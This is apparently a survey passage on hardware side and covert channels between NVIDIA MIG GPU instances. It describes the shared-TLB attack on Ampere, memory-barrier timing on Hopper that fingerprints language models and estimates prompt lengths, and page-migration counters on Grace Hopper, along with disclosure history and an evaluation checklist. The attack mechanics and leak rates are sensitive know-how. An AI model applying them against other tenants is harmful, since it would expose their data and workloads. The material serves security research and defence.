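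By this standard, the memory-barrier attack has good temporal resolution, with a reading every 0.2 milliseconds, but almost no spatial resolution, because the attacker can't tell which other tenant caused a delay. Gu and colleagues found that noise reduced their channel's capacity from a peak of 1.57 kilobits per second on a quiet GPU to between 0.77 and 1.30 with one or two extra workloads.

The audit measures how well papers support their claims, not how many claims are false. Fayolle and colleagues read the papers and looked through the published code but did not rerun the attacks. Their sample includes several of the GPU studies described earlier, such as *Spy in the GPU-box*, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* and *Invalidate+Compare*. It ends too early to include the memory-barrier and page-migration attacks.

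### Why a null result proves little

One working experiment is enough to show that a channel exists, but a negative result applies only to the detector, activities and hardware tested. For example, when Gu and colleagues repeated their work on two GPUs of the older Ampere generation, kernel launches no longer had a detectable effect in another instance. Barriers that a program issued directly still slowed reads in the other instance, so a test of launches alone would have wrongly suggested that barriers on those chips affect only their own instance.

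The length of a test also affects how small a leak it can detect. If single readings vary by about 50 nanoseconds, a real difference of less than about 14 nanoseconds could easily pass for noise in a test with 100 active and 100 idle readings. With 10,000 of each, that threshold drops to about 1.4 nanoseconds. An attacker who shares a GPU for days can collect far more readings than a short test does, although drift limits how much this helps.

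A null result is more informative if the same detector finds a known effect on the same machine. Song and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, together with software that moves its key-value cache to host memory. Their detector's AUC stayed between 0.495 and 0.497 across four kinds of load, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same detector had picked up artificial traffic on that machine.

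The researchers suspect that the server's transfers came in bursts too short to detect. They could not confirm this because the comparable server that did leak ran on different hardware. An operator could conclude that this attack probably fails against that setup, but not that the setup is safe from a better detector.

The eviction test on MIG's L2 cache is stronger evidence because it covered every cache set and used a detector known to work on undivided GPUs. Even so, Gu and colleagues would have missed the cache flush at the end of a context if they had tested only reads and writes.

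### A checklist for papers and vendors' tests

- Did the attacker and victim run in separate GPU instances? Two compute instances, or virtual machines that take turns on one instance, don't count.
- Which GPU generation and driver version did the testers use?
- Does the final attack work without administrator rights, performance counters or a modified driver?
- Did the testers measure the idle baseline close in time to the active state, and repeat the comparison?
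- Which control supports the stated cause, and did anyone confirm that the change took effect?
- For a covert channel, was the message random, how did the testers count lost and inserted bits, and how many runs failed?
- Is there a separate experiment on a victim that doesn't cooperate? Covert-channel speed is no substitute for one.
- For fingerprinting, what would guessing score, and did the test include programs outside the known list? Look for training and test data from different machines or different days.
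- Could the attacker have learned the same thing more simply, for instance from a standard tool that shows how busy the GPU is?
- Were other tenants active during the test?
- If the testers found no leak, could their detector find a known one on the same machine, and what was the smallest effect it could have noticed?
- If a vendor states that a product is unaffected or that a newer chip reduces the leak, does it name the resource and describe the test? Without those details, a customer can't check the claim or tell whether it covers anything beyond the one published attack.

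## The address-translation cache that instances shared

The first published attack on MIG used the last-level TLB, which is missing from NVIDIA's list of divided hardware. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang and colleagues accepted that MIG divides the L2 cache, crossbar ports, memory controllers and DRAM buses. They examined the TLBs, about which NVIDIA had published nothing, and found that all instances on the A100 and A30, both Ampere GPUs, share the last-level TLB.

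Researchers already knew that a TLB could carry data between programs on an undivided GPU. In *(Mis)managed*, Nayak, B. and colleagues (2021) built a covert channel through the last-level TLB of a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card from the older Pascal generation. The channel was slow and error-prone when the two programs took turns, but under MPS, which let them run at the same time, it was forty times faster and reached 81 kilobits per second. The researchers used the channel to leak rows from a database program they had modified.

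### Three levels of TLB

When an SM on an A100 or A30 needs a translation, the GPU checks up to three TLBs in turn and walks the page table if none has it. The table shows the TLB sizes that Zhang and colleagues measured. Reach is the amount of memory whose translations fit in the TLB at once, calculated here from those sizes.

| TLB | Entries | SMs that use it | Reach with 2 MB pages | Reach with 64 KB pages |
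| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First level, data | 16 | A pair | 32 MB | 1 MB |
| Second level | 2,048 | One cluster | 64 GB | 2 GB |
| Last level | 4,096 | All SMs on the GPU | 128 GB | 4 GB |

A cluster is a large group of SMs that MIG always assigns to a single instance. The first level also has a separate TLB for instructions, again with 16 entries.

Each entry in the two larger TLBs has sixteen slots for neighbouring pages, so with 2 MB pages it covers a 32 MB block. The second level has 2,048 entries and therefore covers 64 GB. Compute programs normally get 2 MB pages, but they can also get 64 KB pages if they use managed memory, which the driver moves between the CPU and GPU automatically.

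The last-level TLB has two slices, each with 256 sets of eight ways. Each slice also has a victim buffer, which holds up to eight translations that a set has just evicted. The buffer can hold translations from only one set at a time, so when another set evicts a translation, the buffer discards its contents before accepting the new one.

### Mapping the TLBs with stale translations

Timing reads, which is how researchers often map a cache, could not reliably show which TLB had supplied a translation on these GPUs. Reads usually took less than 850 cycles if any of the three levels held the translation, and the times for different levels overlapped. Only a miss in all three stood out, at more than 1,250 cycles.

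Zhang and colleagues used a method other researchers had developed for CPUs. A TLB keeps copies of page-table entries. The hardware does not update a copy when the original changes, so the driver normally makes the TLB discard it. If someone changes the page table without discarding the copy, the copy becomes stale, and a program can find out whether the TLB still holds it.

Suppose a virtual page points to a physical page that contains the number 1. The researchers read the virtual page, which puts the translation in the TLB, and then run the sequence of accesses they want to test. Next, they change the page table in memory so that the same virtual page points to a physical page containing the number 2, and read it again. If they get 1, the TLB still had the old translation. If they get 2, the test accesses had evicted it and the GPU read the new translation from the page table. The result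 doesn't depend on small timing differences. Invalidate+Compare, which members of the same team later helped develop, also checks the value a read returns.

This method of mapping the TLBs requires full control of the machine. The researchers modified NVIDIA's driver to copy out the GPU's memory, searched the copy for page tables, and changed entries through a small window that gives the CPU access to GPU memory. A tenant couldn't do this, but would need only the finished map to carry out an attack.

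To count the ways in a set, the researchers started with a long list of pages that together evicted a chosen translation. They removed one page at a time and put it back only if the eviction stopped without it. In the second-level TLB, eight pages always remained, so each set had eight ways. In the last-level TLB of the A100 and A30, sixteen remained, but sixteen ways would imply about twice the capacity they had measured for the whole TLB. They eventually attributed eight of the sixteen to the victim buffer.

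Another test showed that instructions have their own first-level TLB. While a program was running, the researchers filled the TLBs with data translations and redirected the program's code page to a page of zeros. The program would have crashed if the GPU had looked up the new translation. It kept running, so the data accesses had not evicted the old translation for its code.

The new method also corrected earlier findings. Zhang and colleagues found that each entry has fixed slots for sixteen neighbouring virtual pages, and that rearranging the physical pages made no difference. Nayak and colleagues had concluded from timing that the GPU merges sixteen translations into one entry when the pages are next to each other in both virtual and physical memory. Zhang and colleagues also found a third level on newer GPUs that previous studies had missed.

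### The same TLB in every instance

To test whether two SMs shared a TLB, the researchers ran a thread on each. One thread accessed a very large number of pages, while the other accessed few enough for their translations to fit in the TLB. If the second thread still lost translations from the TLB, the SMs had to be sharing it.

Researchers first mapped the TLBs of the A30 and A100 with MIG off, then repeated the tests inside MIG instances. The last-level TLB had the same number of slices, sets and ways in both cases. If MIG had divided it, each instance should have had a smaller one. Further tests confirmed that a program in one instance could evict translations belonging to another.

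Most programs would rarely use the shared TLB once they had started. Each instance has its own second-level TLB, which covers 64 GB, while no instance on these GPUs had more than 40 GB of memory. A program that fills a 12 GB instance with 2 MB pages needs about 384 of the 2,048 entries. After it has accessed all its memory once, the second-level TLB can usually supply every translation.

An attacker can get past the second-level TLB without filling it, because each set holds only eight entries. If a program repeatedly reads nine pages that need separate entries in the same set, each new translation replaces the one the program will need next under the LRU rule, so every read misses. The GPU then has to check the last-level TLB each time, even though the program uses very little memory. With either 64 KB or 2 MB pages, the second-level TLB and each slice of the last-level TLB choose sets the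 same way, so the same pages collide in both.

### Sending data from one instance to another

The covert channel uses the two victim buffers. In one GPU instance, the receiver repeatedly reads two groups of pages, one for each slice of the last-level TLB. Each group needs slightly more translations than a set can hold, but the victim buffer holds the extras, so the reads stay below 850 cycles.

The sender, in another instance, forces evictions in one slice to send a 0 and in the other to send a 1. These evictions push the receiver's translations out of that slice's buffer, and the receiver's reads then take more than 1,250 cycles. The two programs don't need to use the same set, because an eviction from any other set in the slice also empties the buffer. The receiver can tell when the sender is idle because reads in both groups stay fast.

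Zhang and colleagues first sent 65,536 random bits ten times between two halves of an A30 in their laboratory, at 31.47 kilobits per second with an average error rate of 0.21%. Most errors occurred in long runs of identical bits, when the receiver miscounted how many had arrived. Adding pauses between bits made them easier to count, which eliminated the errors but lowered the rate to 18.04 kilobits per second.

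They then tried the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. They registered several accounts and got three of them onto one A100. The receiver and the victim, whose program contained the sender, each had a quarter of the GPU, and the third account had the other half. In two of the tests, one of the accounts trained ResNet-50, a neural network for classifying images.

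| Other work on the GPU | Speed without pauses (kilobits per second) | Average error rate | Speed with pauses (kilobits per second) | Average error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.36 | 0.23% | 17.48 | 0% |
| Third account trains ResNet-50 | 31.30 | 0.22% | 17.35 | 0% |
| Victim trains ResNet-50 | 25.42 | 0.47% | 14.39 | 0.28% |

Training in the third instance had almost no effect, as expected, because the training program seldom uses the last-level TLB. Training in the victim's own instance slowed the channel by about a fifth, mainly because the sender had to take turns with the training program. If the sender's turn ended halfway through a bit, the receiver could miss that bit or count it twice.

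The researchers measured errors by edit distance, but with so few errors the choice of measure hardly matters. The capacity formula gives about 24.3 kilobits per second for the slowest case without pauses.

At 25.42 kilobits per second, a sender could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. Stealing a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about nine and a half days, assuming the attacker could keep both instances on the same GPU.

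Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the sender in a machine-learning framework, the software developers use to build and train models. The attacker would have to get that code into the victim's instance and place the receiver on the same GPU. The cloud test showed that separate accounts could share a GPU, but the researchers owned all three accounts and did not test how easily an attacker could get onto the same GPU as a particular customer.

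### Recognising a neighbour's software

Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary side-channel attack against a victim that did not cooperate. On their own A30, they used Prime+Probe on the last-level TLB from one instance while a program in another started training a model. They recorded which sets the victim used during the first 30 seconds.

The start of a program is a good time to observe it because the second-level TLB doesn't yet hold its translations. Frameworks also load models and data in different orders and at different times. The researchers recorded six frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, MXNet, MATLAB, PaddlePaddle and Neural Network Libraries) 100 times each while they trained ResNet-50 on the same images, and their classifier made no mistakes in five-fold cross-validation. By the rule of three, 600 correct answers suggest a true error rate below about 0.5% under those conditions.

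The researchers also tested the classifier, without retraining it, when the victim used a different model, a different set of images, or both. It still identified every framework correctly. The patterns for PyTorch hardly changed, while those for TensorFlow changed more but kept recognisable features.

Gu and colleagues later described this attack as a way to fingerprint a victim's neural network, but the experiment identified only the framework. The PyTorch patterns were similar, which suggests that models would be harder to tell apart, at least with that framework. Knowing the framework may help an attacker work out which of a cloud provider's standard software packages a customer uses, but it doesn't directly reveal anything about the customer's data.

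The attack also has to catch the victim while it is loading, so an attacker who arrives an hour into a training run would probably see very little. The classifier had to distinguish only six frameworks, all installed from official packages and run on one laboratory machine. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the commercial cloud, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against customized software or beside tenants who were starting programs of their own.

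### How much a neighbour can slow a program

Sharing a TLB can also slow a program down, because evictions caused by another instance force it to repeat page-table walks. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that repeatedly read 3,700 widely spaced objects in managed memory. Each object needed its own TLB entry, so the program needed more than the 2,048 entries in the second-level TLB but fewer than the 4,096 in the last level. It took 6.34 seconds alone and 8.11 seconds while a program in another instance kept overwriting the last-level TLB, a slowdown of 28%. The researchers chose this program because it depends on the shared TLB, and most programs that use 2 MB pages would not.

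Much larger losses appear in *STAR*, a later paper on TLB design (2024) by Li, Wang and colleagues, including a researcher at NVIDIA. It describes the last-level TLB as still shared by all instances. The paper notes that sharing lets an instance that needs more entries use those its neighbours don't need, but demanding programs also evict each other's translations. The researchers measured slowdowns on an A100 with MIG on, then studied the problem in a simulator.

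The simulation covered eleven combinations of three programs, with each program in its own instance. On average, performance was 40% lower than when each program ran alone. It fell by 48% in the combination that used the TLBs most heavily and hardly at all in the one that used them least.

The simulated GPU had far smaller TLBs than Zhang and colleagues found on the A100, with 128 entries instead of 2,048 at the second level and 1,024 instead of 4,096 at the last level. Li and colleagues also used 64 KB pages, which they called the default under MIG, but Zhang and colleagues found that programs normally get 2 MB pages. Together, these choices gave the simulated second-level TLB a reach of 128 MB instead of 64 GB. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer on an A100 would lose.

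Li and colleagues proposed letting two blocks of addresses share one TLB entry, which would waste fewer slots and improved performance by an average of 28.7% in simulation. Instances would still share the TLB, so the change probably wouldn't prevent leaks.

### Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published their paper in November 2023. Dividing the TLB would require changing the hardware, so it can't help customers using existing A100 and A30 cards.

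Whether newer GPUs have the same flaw is less certain:

| GPU generation | What NVIDIA says about the leak | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere | Opened a ticket after the report | Instances share the last-level TLB, and the covert channel works (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Hopper | Leak mitigated, according to Gu and colleagues | No published test found |
| Blackwell | Stronger MIG isolation, with no details about the TLB | No published test found |

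Neither the survey by Wang and Oswald nor the paper by Li and colleagues is evidence that the leak exists on Hopper. The survey says that Zhang and colleagues studied the H100, but they tested two Turing cards and four Ampere cards, of which only the A30 and A100 support MIG. Li and colleagues mention the H100 as a GPU that supports MIG, but they take their account of the shared TLB from Zhang and colleagues and ran their hardware experiment on an A100.

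The evidence that Hopper fixes it is also weak. Gu and colleagues attribute the claim to NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on confidential computing and do not report a test of their own. Nertney does not mention TLBs in that paper's discussion of side channels, and Nertney and Mandakolathur do not mention them in the equivalent part of the 2025 edition.

NVIDIA's published descriptions also leave unclear which customers the claim covers. The TLB fix may be one of the extra protections between instances that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described for confidential mode, and so not help customers using ordinary MIG. If NVIDIA instead gave each instance its own share of the TLB in hardware, ordinary MIG customers would benefit too.

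After both the memory-barrier attack and the virtual-GPU attack, NVIDIA promised better isolation on newer chips, but it didn't explain how the TLBs would change.

An independent researcher could check whether instances on an H100 or B200 still share a TLB by using the mapping tools that Zhang and colleagues released, though the tools might need changes for newer page tables. If a program in one instance could evict another instance's translations, that would show they share one. If it couldn't, the researcher would need to show, before concluding that they don't, that the same test works on an A100 and that the failure wasn't caused by a change in how the newer GPU assigns addresses to sets.

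## Memory barriers that cross the cache partition

NVIDIA lists the L2 cache as divided between instances, unlike the TLB used in the Ampere attack, and reads and writes in one instance never evict another's cache lines. But Gu and colleagues found that one instance can still delay another inside that cache through memory barriers, which a program on a Hopper GPU triggers whenever it launches a kernel. An attacker in a separate instance can therefore track the timing of a victim's kernel launches.

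### What a memory barrier does

A GPU doesn't always complete memory operations in the order a program lists them. Suppose one thread writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to show the result is ready. A second thread waits for the flag and then reads the result. If the flag reaches memory first, the second thread may read an old value. A memory barrier between the two writes prevents this by making the GPU finish the first before it starts the second. The second thread needs a barrier between its two reads for the same reason.

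Each barrier has a scope, which determines where the finished write must be visible. NVIDIA documents three, the narrowest of which covers one block of threads, all running on the same SM. A GPU-wide barrier also covers threads on other SMs, which exchange data through the L2 cache. A system-wide barrier extends to the CPU and other devices. The researchers found two more scopes in the GPU's native code, but one behaved like the thread-block scope and the other like the GPU-wide scope.

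The experiments suggest that the hardware applies a GPU-wide barrier to the whole chip even under MIG. This should be unnecessary, because a program under MIG can run only on the SMs in its own instance.

### Tracing the extra requests to barriers

The profiler that had counted extra L2 requests while another instance launched kernels also sorts requests by type. Almost all the extra ones were barriers:

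| Activity in the other instance | L2 requests recorded | Barriers among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Launching kernels | 43,000 | 42,000 |
| Freeing GPU memory | 39,000 | 38,000 |
| Filling memory with a value | 35,000 | 34,000 |
| Copying memory | 32,000 | 31,000 |
| Creating or destroying contexts | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The profiler should have counted only requests from the program it was monitoring, which issued no barriers. Gu and colleagues proposed that NVIDIA's driver issues barriers during these activities, and that each barrier starts an operation in every instance's part of the L2 cache. The hardware counters record the operation, and the profiler wrongly attributes it to the monitored program.

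The control experiment with barriers of different scopes supports this. Thread-block barriers had no effect, GPU-wide barriers raised only the count of GPU-wide barriers, and system-wide barriers raised only the system-wide count. A general disturbance, such as from a busy neighbour's power use, would not have depended on the barrier's scope in this way.

The researchers didn't trace the driver's commands, so they inferred that a kernel launch issues barriers. The profiler recorded both GPU-wide and system-wide barriers during launches, but only system-wide ones when the other program freed memory.

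Launching kernels more often increased the number of barriers, but using more threads per kernel or larger memory buffers did not. The barriers therefore reveal how often a victim launches kernels, but not directly how large each kernel is.

### A delay of about eleven cycles

To find out what a tenant could detect without the profiler, the researchers measured how much ordinary reads in one instance slowed while a program in another instance issued barriers. The table shows these measurements with the profiler's counts for the same number of threads.

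| Threads issuing barriers | GPU-wide barriers counted | Reads slowed by | System-wide barriers counted | Reads slowed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 56,000 | 0.8% | 32,000 | 0.4% |
| 256 | 111,000 | 1.8% | 61,000 | 1.0% |
| 512 | 194,000 | 3.2% | 103,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,024 | 194,000 | 3.2% | 104,000 | 1.7% |

Both the count and the delay stopped rising at 512 threads, probably because the hardware could not process barriers any faster. In every row, reads slowed by about 1% for each 60,000 to 80,000 barriers counted. Kernel launches fit the same ratio, with 42,000 barriers and a 0.6% slowdown, which is good evidence that launches delay reads through barriers.

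Writes slowed by less than 0.1%. The effect on reads was larger when the data were already in the L2 cache than when they had to come from DRAM, and it appeared only when the detector had many reads in progress. A plausible explanation is that a barrier occupies part of the cache very briefly. A single read would usually avoid this delay, but with thousands in progress, some would have to wait.

The attack used a stricter read instruction, and kernel launches slowed these reads by 0.7%. With many threads competing, each read took roughly 1,570 cycles, so the delay was about 11 cycles, or 6 nanoseconds at the GPU's top clock speed.

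Whether an attacker can use such a small delay depends on how much the readings vary by themselves. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 cycles. If the attacker sets a threshold halfway between the idle and active averages, about 29% of readings will fall on the wrong side. With a standard deviation of 3 cycles, only about 3% will. (These standard deviations are invented, and the calculation assumes a normal distribution.)

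Ordinary reads resembled the noisy case, and the stricter reads resembled the steady one. Gu and colleagues found the stricter instruction, LD.STRONG.GPU, in NVIDIA's library code but found no official description of it. The compiler uses it for variables that threads access atomically and for reads that bypass the L1 cache.

The researchers believe that it enforces a stricter order between memory operations, but they don't explain why its timing is steadier. Bypassing the L1 cache can't be the whole reason, since the ordinary reads in this comparison also came from the L2 cache. The researchers also timed atomic operations and barriers. Both slowed slightly on average, but individual readings varied too much to be useful.

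This is a contention channel, so clearing the cache between tenants would not stop the attack.

### Sending data across the partition

The researchers turned the delay into a covert channel called Membar+Load. The sender launches kernels repeatedly to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. The receiver, in another instance, issues many strict reads in parallel and checks whether they take longer than usual. Neither program needs special privileges, and the two can run on different CPUs in the same server.

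On an otherwise quiet H100, the channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kilobits per second. At that rate, a sender could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a sixth of a second. Leaking the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about five months, compared with nine and a half days over the TLB channel on an A100.

The researchers used kernel launches because ordinary programs perform them too, so the same method could also be used for spying. A sender that issued GPU-wide barriers directly could probably transmit faster, since it could slow ordinary reads about five times as much as kernel launches do.

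Other tenants reduce the capacity because their barriers delay the receiver's reads as well. The researchers measured this with one or two extra programs that launched kernels at fixed rates:

| Launches per second by other programs | Capacity with one extra program | Capacity with two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.30 kilobits per second | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

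The channel lost about half its capacity in the worst case but still worked. A language model in a neighbouring instance would probably cause more noise than these programs did. GPT-Neo 1.3B launches about 19,000 kernels in one inference run. In the researchers' setup, a run took no more than three seconds, so the model averaged more than 6,000 launches per second.

### Recognising a language model

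The attacker takes a reading every 0.2 milliseconds, or 15,000 readings in three seconds, and a victim running GPT-Neo launches more kernels than that in the same time. Most readings therefore show how densely launches occurred rather than the exact time of each one.

The density still varied enough between models to identify them. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 public models, reduced each trace to 3,000 points, and trained a neural network to name the model from the trace. In five-fold cross-validation, the average F1 score was 94.28%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Precision and recall were almost the same.

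The average F1 was 93.71% for the encoder-decoder models on the list, which are often used for translation and summarisation, and 94.58% for the decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots. None of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed those that would not otherwise fit in the GPU's memory.

A model's name can reveal what a customer is doing. One of the 20, for example, only translates English into German. Some services choose a model based on the user's question, so identifying the model would also give a clue about the question. An attacker might also use the name to choose inputs known to make that model misbehave.

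The score doesn't measure how the attack would handle models outside the list. Such models could make most of its identifications wrong, as in the earlier examples. The researchers also tested the fingerprinting with only the attacker and victim running on the GPU, although they tested the covert channel with other programs running.

### Estimating the length of prompts and answers

An attacker who knows which model a victim is running can estimate the answer's length from how long the decode phase lasts. The researchers measured decoding time for each answer length and set time thresholds between neighbouring lengths. In tests on GPT-Neo 1.3B with answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack identified the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

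The attacker can be this precise because each token took much longer to decode than the interval between readings. An answer of about 30 tokens took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to decode, or roughly 60 milliseconds per token. The attacker gets about 300 readings in that time and can locate the end of the answer to within a small fraction of a token.

The attacker's main difficulty is predicting the model's speed. A 100-token answer would take about 6 seconds at the same rate, and one token more or less changes that by only 1%. An error of half a percent in the predicted speed could therefore put the estimate off by a token. The experiment succeeded while the GPU was free to adjust its own clock speed, which suggests that speeds were steady enough on that machine.

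But the attacker would need to calibrate the boundaries for the victim's model, software and instance size, and the paper doesn't describe a test on another machine. More efficient serving software would also give the attacker fewer readings per token, because each token would take less time.

Prompt length is harder to estimate because prefill time grows less than proportionally with it. With GPT-Neo, the researchers could distinguish prompt lengths with just over 90% accuracy, but only in steps of about 15 tokens, or 11 words. On Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that even steps of this size were very difficult to distinguish.

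These lengths can suggest the task, though they don't reveal the words. For example, a long prompt with a short answer could mean the user asked for a summary.

The attack also assumes that the victim serves one prompt at a time, because an attacker can't reliably tell which answer length belongs to which prompt when there are several. Gu and colleagues argue that customers are more likely to use MIG for light workloads, where one prompt at a time is common. That seems reasonable for someone running a private model, but a company serving many users from one instance would have good reason to batch their prompts.

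### Graphs, traffic images and mixtures of experts

Other programs also launch kernels in patterns that depend on their input. The researchers tested three of them, all on a smaller scale than the language models.

- A victim ran breadth-first search, which explores a network outward from a starting point, on one of five social-network graphs. The attacker identified the graph with an F1 score of 98.4%, because the size and structure of a graph affect how many kernels the search launches and how long each one runs.
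- An object-detection model processed images from traffic cameras. It does extra work for each object it finds, and the attacker distinguished light from heavy traffic with an F1 score of 83%. The test used only 50 images, so the true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.
- A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to one of several specialised parts of the network, processed 20 different prompts. The prompts had the same number of tokens but used the parts differently, and the attacker distinguished them with an F1 score of 99%.

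The third result is the only one in the paper where the attacker learned anything about a prompt besides its length. But the attacker had already recorded the model processing each of the 20 prompts, and the researchers had chosen them because they used different parts of the model. An attacker could perhaps check whether a victim submitted a known prompt, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct an unfamiliar one.

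### Hopper and Ampere

The researchers repeated their tests on a second Hopper GPU, the H200, and on two Ampere GPUs. Barriers crossed between instances on all of them, but kernel launches triggered barriers only on Hopper.

| | H100 and H200 (Hopper) | A100 and A30 (Ampere) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barriers issued directly by a program | Slow reads in other instances | Slow reads in other instances |
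| Kernel launches | Trigger barriers | Do not trigger barriers |
| Copying, filling or freeing memory | Triggers barriers | Triggers barriers |
| Creating or destroying contexts | Triggers barriers | Triggers barriers |
| Covert channel | Works | Works, if the sender does not rely on kernel launches |
| Spying on kernel launches | Works | Fails |

An attacker on Ampere can observe far less from an ordinary program. The GPT-Neo run, for example, included fewer than 1,000 calls that copied, filled or freed memory. A program that constantly moves data because the data doesn't fit in GPU memory might still reveal something, but the researchers did not test one.

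A customer can't avoid both known leaks simply by choosing the older generation, because instances on the A100 and A30 share a last-level TLB.

It isn't clear why launches behave differently on the two generations. The researchers tried drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 and several versions of CUDA, and none changed the results on either generation. The Ampere results show that a GPU can launch kernels without producing barriers that other instances can detect.

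### Disclosure and the vendors' responses

Gu and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report and on 25 July asked them to keep it confidential for three months. It lifted that restriction on 13 October, and their paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026.

NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of any plan to fix Hopper GPUs, and no public fix is known. Nobody has published a test of NVIDIA's claim that Blackwell isolates instances better, or a test of the attack on any driver released after July 2025.

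NVIDIA still advertises stronger isolation than customers can apparently use. Its product page says that Hopper and Blackwell support MIG while "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". In an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reported that MIG would not start with confidential computing on. The reply said that NVIDIA did not currently support the combination.

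In February 2026, AMD published a security brief titled *AMD GPU Timing-Based Side Channels*, which listed no vulnerability numbers. Its subject and date fit the brief AMD had promised the researchers, but the title doesn't make clear which attack the brief addresses.

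## Page-migration counters and the shared driver

The TLB and memory-barrier channels both run inside the GPU. On Grace Hopper, the module that joins an Arm-based CPU to a Hopper GPU, tenants also share the hardware and software that move data between CPU and GPU memory. PAGE404, an attack that Nazaraliyev and colleagues will present at the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, exploits a small table of counters in the GPU and the driver that responds to them. Each provides a channel between MIG instances, but the two channels expose different victims.

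### When a page moves to the GPU

The GPU reads CPU memory slowly, so moving the data it uses often into GPU memory saves time. NVIDIA's software decides what to move in two ways. With managed memory, a page moves the first time the GPU touches it, and the program waits for the copy. With system-allocated memory, which a program gets from the operating system through an ordinary call such as malloc, the GPU first reads the page across the link to the CPU, and the page moves only if the reads continue. According to *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024), an early performance study of Grace Hopper, a program benefits from the second method only if it clearly uses some pages more than others.

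When an access counter reaches 256, the default threshold, the GPU writes a notice into a buffer and interrupts the CPU. NVIDIA's driver then copies a 64 KB page into GPU memory while the program keeps running. A program can detect from its read times whether the page has moved.

The migration counter counts only reads that cross the link. The researchers showed this by reading through CPU memory in steps of different sizes. With steps of 32, 64 or 128 bytes, a page moved after 256 reads. With 16-byte steps, it took twice as many reads, because the GPU fetches 32 bytes at a time and every second read came from its L1 cache.

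*Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025) reports that the Grace CPU has no access counters, so pages that have moved away from it don't return automatically. An attacker can't get another reading from a page that has moved, so PAGE404 uses a new page for each reading. It also skips every other page so that the driver doesn't start moving neighbouring pages in advance.

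Each reading thus uses 128 KB of CPU memory, so the longest recordings, with about 737,000 readings, use about 90 GB. A limit on a container's memory would shorten such a recording or force the spy to stop and find fresh pages.

### One pool of 256 counters

To test whether instances share the counters, the researchers had one program read a target page 254 times, two short of the threshold. A second program then read many pages of its own, and the first program read the target page twice more. The target page moved out of CPU memory if it still had its counter, but stayed there if the other pages had taken the counter, because its count had restarted from zero.

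The target usually stopped moving once the second program had used about 360 to 380 pages. The result was the same whether the programs ran on an undivided GPU or in separate MIG instances. The instances must therefore share counters, because the second program could not have affected the first if each instance had its own.

Further tests with a modified driver revealed eight sets of 32 counters, or 256 in total, for the whole GPU. *Ember* (2026), a paper on GPU memory management, also gives roughly 256 for NVIDIA GPUs. The earlier test needed more than 256 pages because a page can displace the target's counter only if it belongs to the same set. Random pages spread over all eight sets, so it takes 256 on average, and often more, to put 32 in the target's set. Some pages also share a counter with another page and so add nothing.

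Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, or 32 pages. The hardware assigns each counter to one of eight sets using three functions, each of which checks whether certain physical-address bits contain an odd number of ones. Reading any page in the 2 MB region raises the same count, and when it reaches 256, the driver moves the page the GPU read last.

All the counters together cover only 512 MB. A program that repeatedly uses more CPU memory than that will keep displacing counters, including those of its neighbours. When a set is full, the hardware reassigns the counter with the lowest count if that count is below seven. If every counter in the set has reached seven, it reassigns the least recently used one. A program that reads many regions only once or twice therefore does not displace a neighbour's well-used counter.

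Counts can also persist after the program that produced them ends. The researchers ran a program that read a page 128 times and ended, then ran it again for another 128 reads of the same physical page. On an otherwise idle GPU, the page did not migrate, because the driver resets all the counters when a program starts and no other is running. With another program running in the background, the driver did not reset the counters, and the page migrated after the second 128 reads. Resets could therefore be rare on a busy shared GPU.

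This persistence might allow a more precise attack. Suppose a spy and a victim own different pages in the same 2 MB region. The spy reads its page 100 times and waits for the victim to run. If the spy's page then moves after 96 more reads, the victim must have made the other 60 of the 256 reads that trigger a move. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say a spy could estimate the victim's count to within 5%, but they present this as a future possibility and give no results from a real victim. The spy would also need the operating system to place its page in the same region as the victim's.

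### Sending bits by displacing a counter

The first covert channel works like Prime+Probe, with counters in place of cache lines. The receiver reads a page until its counter is just below the threshold, pauses, and then makes the last few reads. During the pause, the sender sends a 1 by using enough pages in the same set to displace the receiver's counter, so the receiver's page does not move. It sends a 0 by doing nothing, and the page moves.

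Ordinary programs can't see the physical addresses that determine each region's set. But Grace Hopper supports 512 MB huge pages, and each contains exactly 32 regions for every set. A tenant who can obtain huge pages therefore doesn't need the modified driver that the researchers used to study the hardware.

The researchers sent 10,000 random bits between instances and measured errors by edit distance. The last column below lists values calculated from their results with the capacity formula, including those for the second covert channel, which uses delays in the driver.

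| Channel | Raw speed (bits per second) | Error rate | Capacity (bits per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counters, one set | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| Counters, two sets | 15,500 | About 5% | 11,100 |
| Driver delay, successful runs only | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 |

Using a second set raised the raw speed by 82% but the capacity by only about 47%, because the error rate also rose. The receiver has to wait for the driver to move each page, and with two pages in progress, its requests delay each other. The receiver can't distinguish a page that moves too late from one that lost its counter.

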